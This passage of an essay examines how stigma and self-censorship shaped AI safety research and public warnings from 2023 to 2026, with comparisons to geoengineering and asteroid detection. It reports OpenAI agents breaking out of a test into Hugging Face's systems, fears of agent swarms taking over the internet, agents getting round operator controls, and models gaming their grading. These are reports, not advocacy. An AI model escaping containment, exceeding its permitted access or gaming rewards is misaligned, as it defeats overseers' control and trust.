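Actual punishment seems to be fairly rare. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a survey of US faculty in which between 4 and 11 per cent had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research. But if people warn each other by retelling such cases, a few cases could influence many people who were never threatened.

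People who stay silent may also differ from those who keep talking. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* reports a survey of about 400 professors on ten contested conclusions in their field. More conservative professors censored themselves more on all ten, with correlations between conservatism and self-censorship of 0.20 to 0.35. An official who judged expert opinion from public statements would therefore get a skewed as well as incomplete picture. Nobody has published a comparable study of AI researchers, whose politics may affect their willingness to speak less than their employers do.

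### Undone science near the refineries

Undone science is feasible, useful research that nobody carried out because of how a field is organised or funded. Frickel and colleagues document an example from neighbourhoods beside oil refineries and chemical plants in Louisiana and California. Regulators typically measured air quality there by sampling for 24 hours every sixth day and calculating an average. Residents worried more about short bursts of pollution from accidents or from plants burning off gas. A burst lasting a few minutes had a five in six chance of falling on a day without sampling, and on a sampling day the average would obscure it.

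In 1994 a Californian engineering firm designed a cheap sampler, called a bucket, that residents could use to capture air over a few minutes. Laboratories analysed these samples using the same federal method as for official ones. In 2001 campaigners announced that a sample taken near a refinery in New Sarpy, Louisiana, contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene, which can cause cancer.

State officials correctly replied that a few minutes of air could not be compared with a limit set for a long-term average. Ten minutes at 29 times a limit adds only about 60 per cent of that limit to an eight-hour average. But residents wanted to know whether the bursts were making them ill, and the official measurements could not show this. Bucket results in the nearby town of Norco led Shell to begin an extensive monitoring programme in 2002, but it also measured long-term averages.

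This gap could form without anyone threatening a scientist, because regulators and companies paid for the measurements that the rules required, and the rules were about averages. An AI developer could leave a similar gap without stigmatising anyone, by running only the tests that laws or customers require.

Frickel and colleagues also describe "undoable" research. Some campaigners argued that regulators could never test all the thousands of chlorine compounds one by one, however much money they had. Ng objected to early AI safety research partly on similar grounds, because he doubted that anyone could study the faults of a machine whose design nobody knew.

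### Solar geoengineering before and after 2006

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. In the best-known proposal, aircraft, balloons or guns would put sulphur into the stratosphere, where it would form reflective particles. Volcanic eruptions can cool the Earth in the same way. Mount Pinatubo's eruption in 1991 cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C the following year.

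Many climate scientists avoided the subject of geoengineering, partly for fear that a cheap remedy would weaken support for cutting emissions. Lawrence and Crutzen (2016), in *Was Breaking the Taboo on Research on Climate Engineering via Albedo Modification*, asked whether opening the subject to research had created this danger or had been a moral duty. The scientists who avoided geoengineering took global warming seriously and wanted to protect what they considered the right response to it, whereas people who mocked warnings about AI usually thought the danger was imaginary.

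Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, doubted such schemes until about 2004. In *Should we flood the air with sulfur?* (Stafford, 2006), he said he took up the idea out of "desperation" at the failure to reduce emissions. In *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (Crutzen, 2006), he wrote that research on it "should not be tabooed". He estimated that using sulphur to offset the warming from cleaner air would cost $25 billion to $50 billion a year, and he insisted that the possibility must not become an excuse for weak climate policy. The journal printed six critical commentaries alongside his essay.

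Crutzen's essay shows how little anyone knew about the scheme. Only researchers at the Livermore laboratory had modelled it, and their first simulation, published in 2000, dimmed the sun by 1.8 per cent and included no sulphur. Crutzen had to estimate the damage to the ozone layer from the effects of past volcanic eruptions, and he asked for further studies of the effects on living things. Ben Kravitz, now a climate modeller at Indiana University, recalls in SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026) that when he entered the field in 2007, he read every paper published on geoengineering in a couple of days.

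The taboo on geoengineering was meant to keep people from relying on it, but it also held back evidence that might have put them off it. If a government had decided to try the scheme in 2006, its advisers could have told it very little about the side effects, and opponents would have lacked the research they needed to show that the scheme was dangerous.

Publications multiplied after the essay appeared. Govindasamy Bala, who ran the Livermore simulations with Ken Caldeira, remembers the subject as taboo before then and gives Crutzen much of the credit. Ina Möller, a political scientist at Wageningen University, is less sure. She points out that American government advisers discussed reflecting sunlight in 1965, that the National Academy of Sciences gave geoengineering a section of a 1992 report, and that official workshops were already reviving interest in 2003 and 2004. She thinks Crutzen's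 prize made him the ideal figurehead for a change that had other causes.

Both accounts could be partly right, since officials can discuss an idea while scientists hesitate to build a career on it. The delay doesn't explain all of today's ignorance. After twenty years of more open research, scientists are still unsure how the scheme would affect rainfall, regional temperatures and ozone. They would probably have reached the same questions sooner if they had started in the early 1990s.

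It is also unclear whether the original fear, that open research would weaken support for emissions cuts, was justified. Carbon dioxide emissions were already rising while the taboo held, so their continued rise to a record in 2025, more than 25 per cent above the 2006 level, is weak evidence either way.

### How much AI research is about safety

Safety research has grown quickly at the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS:

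| Year | Share on AI safety | Papers on AI safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

If safety had kept its 2022 share, the 2026 figure would be about 115 papers instead of 999. Most of the newcomers seem to come from outside the small group of organisations and funders that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of these organisations or funders, compared with about one in six in 2026.

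These figures come from a language model that classified each paper by its title and abstract. Different definitions give very different shares, so the trend at the conferences is more informative than any single percentage. *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (DailyAI, 2024) describes a Georgetown University study of a much wider literature, which found that about 2 per cent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or about 12 per cent.

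Even the trend could mislead, because some of the growth could be a change of label. The researchers Kempner studied removed words that had become risky, whereas AI researchers may be adding the word "safety" now that it is respectable. Someone who studied why image classifiers fail might have called the work "robustness" in 2019 and might call it "safety" now.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, covers what three AI companies published online. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, seemed to rise slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, though the fall may only mean that Anthropic now publishes more about its products. The analysis counts a short blog post and a long paper as one item each, and it can't count unpublished work.

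Companies rarely separate safety spending from their other research, so there is no reliable total. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from an international scientific meeting, calls for safety research to keep pace with AI's capabilities. It says investment in AI this year is on course to exceed the output of a top-30 national economy, which would be around $500 billion. The US government's centre for testing AI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The two budgets combined equal less than 0.02 per cent of that $500 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, since much of the investment buys chips and data centres, and the companies also do their own safety research. But regulators depend on public bodies like these for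 tests that the companies don't control.

### New names for government institutes

Both governments have stopped using "safety" in the names of these bodies, and the American one has changed its name twice.

| Date | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| March 2025 | "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" in US agreements with outside researchers | Terms removed, "reducing ideological bias" added |
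| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| May 2026 | US AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium |
| By October 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |

Work on severe risks seems to have continued in Britain. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) that the AI Security Institute's work "won't change". The release also announced a new team to work on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was disappointed, and UKAuthority quoted its associate director as saying the government appeared to be pivoting away from safety towards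 national security.

However, ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the country could not afford to ignore them. That kept loss of control within the institute's remit. A year later its staff helped run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) still describes it as a body for safety and security research. The clearest omission is bias, which Kyle said other parts of his department were dealing with. The institute's chair said its focus had been on security from the start.

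The American change was more hostile to the word "safety". When the US AI Safety Institute agreed in 2024 to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, its director called safety "essential" to innovation, in a statement from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The new research agreements followed in March. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a WIRED report reprinted by EMEA Tribune, said it was uncertain whether the agreements' wording would much affect most researchers' work. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the institute's new name and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute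 Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Much of the technical work survived under the new names. The consortium's six task groups include one on chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the centre helped a company develop to measure how far AI models help people with potentially harmful work. The centre also addressed loss of control when it joined two security agencies in advising developers what to do if AI agents get round their operators' controls, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

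Stella Biderman, who runs a non-profit that worked with the institute, told WIRED that rewriting the plan had been "necessary to continue to exist". Her remark is similar to those of Kempner's researchers. If she was right, the new vocabulary protected some of the work. It may also have made that work harder to find for legislators searching for "AI safety".

Public access to information has changed more than the technical work. By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, including its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and Congress had been asking why since August. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Regulators in other countries and the companies' customers therefore have less information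 about risks that American officials may have measured.

Stigma is only one possible reason. The centre was also short of staff and leadership. Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The White House may also want to control sensitive findings or avoid embarrassing American companies. At least one of those companies, OpenAI, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

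### Separating stigma from other causes

In 2019 only about one conference paper in 300 was about AI safety, and stigma may have had little to do with it. Many researchers thought dangerous AI was too distant to study. Others couldn't find a problem they could make progress on, and companies earned more from capable models than from understanding how those models might fail. Each of these explanations would account for the small number of papers, so the number alone doesn't show which is right.

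Comparing topics within safety is a little more useful. From 2019 to 2026 the three conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but only 34 on AI systems that scheme or deceive and 9 on controlling systems that may be working against their operators. Stigma could produce this pattern, since scheming machines sound the most like science fiction. But researchers could study the inside of a small model years before any model was capable of much scheming, and interpretability also helps companies improve their products. In addition, many papers on control appear outside these conferences. A fair test would compare topics that are equally useful and difficult but differ in reputation.

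To create such a pair experimentally, researchers could write one plan for testing whether a monitor catches AI agents that disobey instructions and send it to 400 grant reviewers. They would tell half the reviewers that the aim is to prevent a loss of human control and the other half that it is to make AI agents more reliable. The method, cost and difficulty would be identical, so any difference in the scores must come from the stated aim. If 30 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second recommended funding, the 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

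Reviewers might sincerely consider loss of control a less important problem, which would be a judgement rather than a stigma. The experimenters should therefore also ask reviewers how competent the applicant seems. The applicant's aim shouldn't affect that answer, so if reviewers rated an applicant as less competent for mentioning loss of control, that would be stigma in the strict sense.

The timing of safety research's growth is only weak evidence that stigma had held it back. Safety's share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, just after prominent researchers had made the worry respectable by signing the statement on extinction. But ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022, giving researchers capable systems to experiment on and companies a commercial reason to control how those systems behaved. If stigma had been holding people back, researchers with permanent posts should have taken up the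 subject earlier than colleagues still looking for one, whereas a lack of suitable models should have delayed both groups about equally. Kempner found no difference between tenured and untenured researchers, although she had too few of either to be confident.

The American changes of March 2025 allow another comparison, between researchers who depend on federal money and those funded by foundations. Both groups can study the same models and problems. If only the federally funded group stopped writing "safety" after that date, political pressure would be the most likely reason. Someone would then have to read the full papers, not just the titles and abstracts, to find out whether the researchers had stopped doing safety research or only stopped using the word.

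## How AI warnings entered ordinary politics, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who drop an unpopular word can use it again if the subject becomes respectable, as astronomers worried about asteroids discovered. In the 1980s they complained of a "giggle factor", because politicians and even colleagues tended to laugh at the idea that a rock from space might kill millions of people. By 2005 Congress had passed a law requiring a search for such rocks.

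### How asteroids stopped being funny

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two chemists reported that a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out held unusual amounts of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater in Mexico, about 180 kilometres wide, as the likely impact site. In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres across passed within about 700,000 kilometres of the Earth, and astronomers noticed it only after it had gone by.

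Congress asked NASA to study the danger from asteroids. In *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), an international group of astronomers proposed building six telescopes to find more than 90 per cent of the nearby asteroids over a kilometre wide over 25 years. The group estimated that the telescopes would cost about $50 million to build and at least $10 million a year to run.

The astronomers had awkward allies in the weapons scientists who discussed deflecting asteroids with nuclear explosives at a meeting in Los Alamos that January. Critics suspected that the bomb designers were looking for work after the Cold War. The suspicion was reasonable, but the scientists' motives did not affect how many asteroids there were.

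In July 1994, pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter over about a week, leaving dark marks, some as wide as the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. That same week, a House committee voted to have NASA plan a search for objects that could hit Earth. In 1998 NASA undertook to find 90 per cent of the kilometre-wide asteroids within ten years, and it did so slightly late. A 2005 law required it to find 90 per cent of those over 140 metres by the end of 2020. NASA missed that target badly, but by then the obstacle was a lack of funding rather than ridicule. The search also continued despite a false alarm in March 1998, when an astronomer announced that a large asteroid might come dangerously close in 2028 and colleagues ruled out a collision about a day later.

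Respected people had given the warning about asteroids, the public had watched a collision, and officials could choose a remedy with a known price and a measurable result. One case can't show that a warning needs all three. The astronomers also had a separate advantage, since no company was making money from asteroids. The three conditions are still a useful check on what happened with AI.

### Respected speakers in 2023

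In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in TIME that the letter asked for too little and that everyone on Earth would die unless developers stopped indefinitely.

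On 30 March Peter Doocy of Fox News put Yudkowsky's prediction to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. People in the briefing room laughed, and Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery before describing what the administration was already doing about AI. The laughter is weak evidence of what people thought of the danger, because Doocy's deadpan question was funny either way. But the joke let everyone move on without saying whether Yudkowsky was wrong.

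Geoffrey Hinton was harder to laugh at. He left Google that May so that he could speak freely (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He said he no longer thought general AI was decades away, and he put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. He was 75 and famous, so, like Rajan, he had little to fear from his colleagues.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the statement on extinction that Krueger had initiated. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, with hundreds of others. The centre said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. Such knowledge matters to people with high thresholds,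 who wait to speak until they know that many others share their concern.

The statement was short enough for people who disagreed about almost everything else to sign it. But keeping it that short meant leaving out any remedy, so even a senator who fully agreed with it would not have known what to vote for.

### Attention ebbs

The statement got a great deal of press coverage, but the public's interest didn't last. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. In March 2026 a Canadian podcast suggested that people had moved on from the subject to using AI for work, school and planning birthday parties (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Why Did We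 Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026).

Even some of the people most committed to preventing human extinction had become less focused on it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, noticed this shift among longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future. She thought they might be responding to better prospects for alignment, the speed of AI progress or worries about the US government. She also saw plausible social reasons, and was unsure how far to follow her colleagues. Most of these are ordinary reasons to change focus, so the shift is not good evidence that stigma had grown.

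Officials, by contrast, may have begun taking AGI more seriously. In the online discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), a commenter who had co-written a policy report, mostly in 2023, recalled fierce resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI". The commenter said that entire government offices took AGI seriously by mid-2025, whereas two years earlier you would have been lucky to find one official who did. The commenter gave most of the credit to *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a series of essays that newspapers had hardly mentioned. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that search figures are a poor guide to what officials were reading.

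In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, criticized the reasoning rather than the writers, saying that the argument depends on too many things nobody can foresee.

A month later the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The heads of the three companies had signed the 2023 statement, which proposed no remedy, but they did not sign this one.

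### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Like the comet that hit Jupiter, the break-in hurt hardly anyone, but it showed people that something they had heard described as speculation had happened. It was a weaker demonstration than the comet because breaking into a company's computers is much less serious than killing everyone.

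That July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic had already called in June for slowing or suspending development, and Altman said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to the AFP report *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (ETV Bharat, 2026). So slowing AI development was already a respectable subject inside the companies when Jacob Coxon resigned.

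Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of what he wrote. He said that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In an interview with TIME, reprinted in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that no single breakthrough had prompted his decision, but that things were speeding up and were not under control.

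He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private. If that is true, some of the most powerful people in the industry were practicing a mild form of preference falsification.

Coxon did not name them, and several leaders had already given alarming figures in public, which complicates his claim. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20 per cent. They may have softened their tone, however. Zvi had complained in *AI #173* in June 2026 that Amodei's latest essay was "soft-pedaling", and Amodei himself had warned against "doomerism" in an essay that January. But a person can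 describe a danger calmly without hiding it, and outsiders can't tell from the essays alone how frightened the writer is.

Coxon himself had never spoken publicly about his fears before, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Jacob Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race but never called it fake. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he later told Axios that he had not personally seen it compromise on safety to stay ahead, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. His warning was about where the industry was heading, and he had no skipped test or broken rule to report.

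### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied within hours. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He added that the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about what might come from AI systems that improve themselves.

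Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". These replies are good evidence that the fear was sincere and that people could express it without resigning first. They are weaker evidence for the claim about softened phrasing, because none of the three is quoted confirming it in detail.

Axios observed that people inside an AI lab can use a figure like Hubinger's as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety alarm, as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The outsiders' reaction was reasonable, because a company that can't say whether the risk is 1 per cent or 20 hasn't shown that its product is safe.

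Forlini (2026), a Fortune reporter, complained that Coxon had failed to say what anyone was supposed to do. The complaint is only partly fair, because Coxon had written about agreements between American companies to slow down and a possible temporary ban on making models more capable. But he offered little guidance to readers who did not run an AI lab or sit in Congress.

### Why this warning travelled

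Other researchers had left with similar warnings but reached far fewer people. Jan Leike, who had helped run OpenAI's work on controlling highly advanced AI, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, wrote that the world was "in peril". The last figure in the table comes from *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026).

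| Resignation post | Views | When counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Date not given | Lichtenberg |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | After 48 hours | Lichtenberg |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Over 90 million | Within 24 hours | The Bhutanese |
| Coxon | Over 110 million | 9 September | Axios |
| Coxon | Over 150 million | 10 September | Forlini |
| Coxon | 169 million | 13 September | paddo |

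*'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, reported a view count like this as more than 100 million people. View counts can exceed the number of people who saw a post, since someone who scrolls past it three times may count three times, and many of those who saw it won't have read it. Coxon's post still had about 28 times as many views as Leike's.

The blogger thinks the replies made the difference. When earlier researchers resigned, their colleagues stayed silent, but this time people still working at the companies agreed. Lichtenberg gives more weight to timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64 per cent of Americans surveyed by Reuters/Ipsos thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, while 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. Hinton had no such resentment to build on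 in 2023. Both explanations may be right, and because Hubinger replied so soon, nobody can separate the effect of the post from that of his reply.

Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering possibility, which Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and more people hear it. This can happen with a true claim as easily as with a false one. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom the blogger quotes, described the episode as a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already thought once others have done so. That would mean the episode uncovered hidden worry, whereas an availability cascade would have created new worry. Both could have happened at once, the first among researchers and the second among the public, and a count of views isn't enough to tell them apart.

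### Blunder or marketing

According to Axios, people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate "fear marketing". Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. The two readings can't both be right, since one assumes that the post hurt the company and the other that it helped, but neither requires anyone to ask whether Hubinger's statement was true.

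Coxon's finances fit the marketing theory poorly. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, but the temporary ban he raised would probably reduce their value. The theory fits Hubinger better because he still worked for Anthropic, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product seems unlikely to persuade them to buy shares.

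Sceptics also found signs of planning. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. The blogger who describes this timing calls it a press embargo, which is routine for anyone leaving with a public message. The timing shows that Coxon wanted attention, but it doesn't explain why people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him.

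Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, gave a commercial explanation for the wider calls to slow down, suggesting that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. A company might well welcome a slowdown that its rivals had to join. As with the bootleggers and Baptists, this commercial motive would add to the company's concern about danger rather than replace it.

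The old labels had not disappeared either. The headline of Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* mocks him, although the article reports fairly that he did not stand to profit from a higher price for Anthropic. A headline in Fortune's *Dario Amodei* suggests that by late October Anthropic had included the end of humanity among the risk factors it gave to investors. The entry suggests that the lawyers thought leaving extinction out was riskier than including it. It doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic was worried, because lawyers write such lists to protect a company from lawsuits.

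### Amodei's plan

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman and Musk said they agreed. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) compares the essay with Coxon's posts and finds that they share a diagnosis but propose different remedies. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, "including at Anthropic". He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. He also admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents.

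His plan had three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators desks, passes and access like those of their own risk teams, with freedom to publish unfavourable findings.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, for which the US government would have to relax its competition rules.
- Democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei compared to the treaties that capped nuclear missiles.

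Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Infobae objects that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down. In a CNN interview described in Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, Amodei answered that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge of the technology. Whether that is a good reason depends on how far behind those people are and whether they would slow down too.

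In the same interview, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He added that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the whole industry. Coxon did describe a race that trapped everyone in it, but his first post also said that neither company was acting responsibly. By agreeing with a critic in general terms, a chief executive can make a specific accusation easier to overlook.

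Anthropic carried out the first step. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now had access similar to employees'. OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors in November. Nobody has a measure of how much danger an evaluator removes that is equivalent to NASA's measure of its progress on asteroids, which compared the number it had found with the number astronomers expected to exist. The steps that would slow the companies still depend on governments.

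### Congress, Toronto and the midterms

Politicians of both American parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In January 2025 he had asked Musk on his podcast about killer robots annihilating humanity, in a tone that Soares found a bit dismissive. He had also opposed AI regulation for fear of falling behind China. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, said he would soon introduce a bill, which he had already been working on, to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

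Neither senator lost much by saying this. Cruz's remark did not commit him to any bill, and a politician can call a risk frightening and still vote against every proposed remedy.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI models on human feedback and once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon's post. He wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worried that training rewards models for high scores and that they are learning to game the grading instead of helping people, a concern similar to one that had drawn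 stares when Krueger voiced it in Montreal.

AI also became an issue in that month's midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. But the candidates mostly talked about other dangers. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes politicians of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, on electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and on children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring safety rules did well.

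That result weakens the threat from Leading the Future, the industry campaign group, because candidates can now point to people who supported strict AI laws and won. Transformer wrote that strong legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. But a candidate who won by promising cheaper electricity has no particular mandate to restrict superintelligence.

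### The dispute over plain speech

People who worry that AI could cause human extinction have argued for years about whether to say so. Soares thinks many of them, especially in Washington, invite dismissal by sounding embarrassed. He argues that listeners are good at noticing embarrassment and will treat the worry as shameful if the speaker does. He advises people to name the danger they actually believe in, politely but without apology, and to remember that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies share their concern.

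Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where the boldest warning from the other guests was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that a superintelligence would wipe people out, and thought the process could start within three years. If Soares remembers the dinner correctly, it was a small case of pluralistic ignorance, in which the experts hid a fear that the politician already shared.

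In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a supplement to the book, Soares gives four reasons against substituting a safer topic such as deepfakes or bioterrorism. He argues that listeners notice when an argument is not the speaker's real one, and that direct talk gets a better reception. He adds that a law against deepfakes won't stop a superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead people gradually from the safer topic to extinction.

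Soares's main evidence is the praise his book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one said he had no time, and the last, retired general Jack Shanahan, said he doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, also recommended the book. Soares also reports that famous people he emailed without an introduction seldom replied, and that most AI professionals and elected officials declined to comment.

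Commenters on his essay raised good objections. One found the endorsements only moderately convincing, because publishers look for the strongest snippets, and wanted proper research on which ways of speaking work with which audiences. Five out of seven is also a tiny sample, and people who agree to read a book with that title may already be inclined to worry. Another commenter argued that the dinner showed which beliefs an official found persuasive but gave little evidence about how to express them. A third disliked hearing contested claims presented as obvious, because listeners may feel the speaker thinks they are stupid.

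The argument was most specific about SB 1047, a California AI bill that was vetoed. Soares had wanted the bill to talk openly about extinction. A friend of his who had helped draft it thought it failed because it was already slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Cruz and JD Vance had attacked AI regulation as a burden on a normal industry, he said, and a bill that required little more than annual safety reports gave them no reason to think otherwise. He conceded that the evidence fitted both views. A commenter asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares recalled thinking that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he admitted this could be hindsight.

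Some people are also less blunt because they have real doubts about what should be done. One commenter, reasoning from a 25 per cent chance of disaster, could not simply say that AI development should stop, because some ways of stopping it might make things worse. The commenter drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who were sure that the Shah's regime should end but did not foresee what would replace it.

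### What the message test measured

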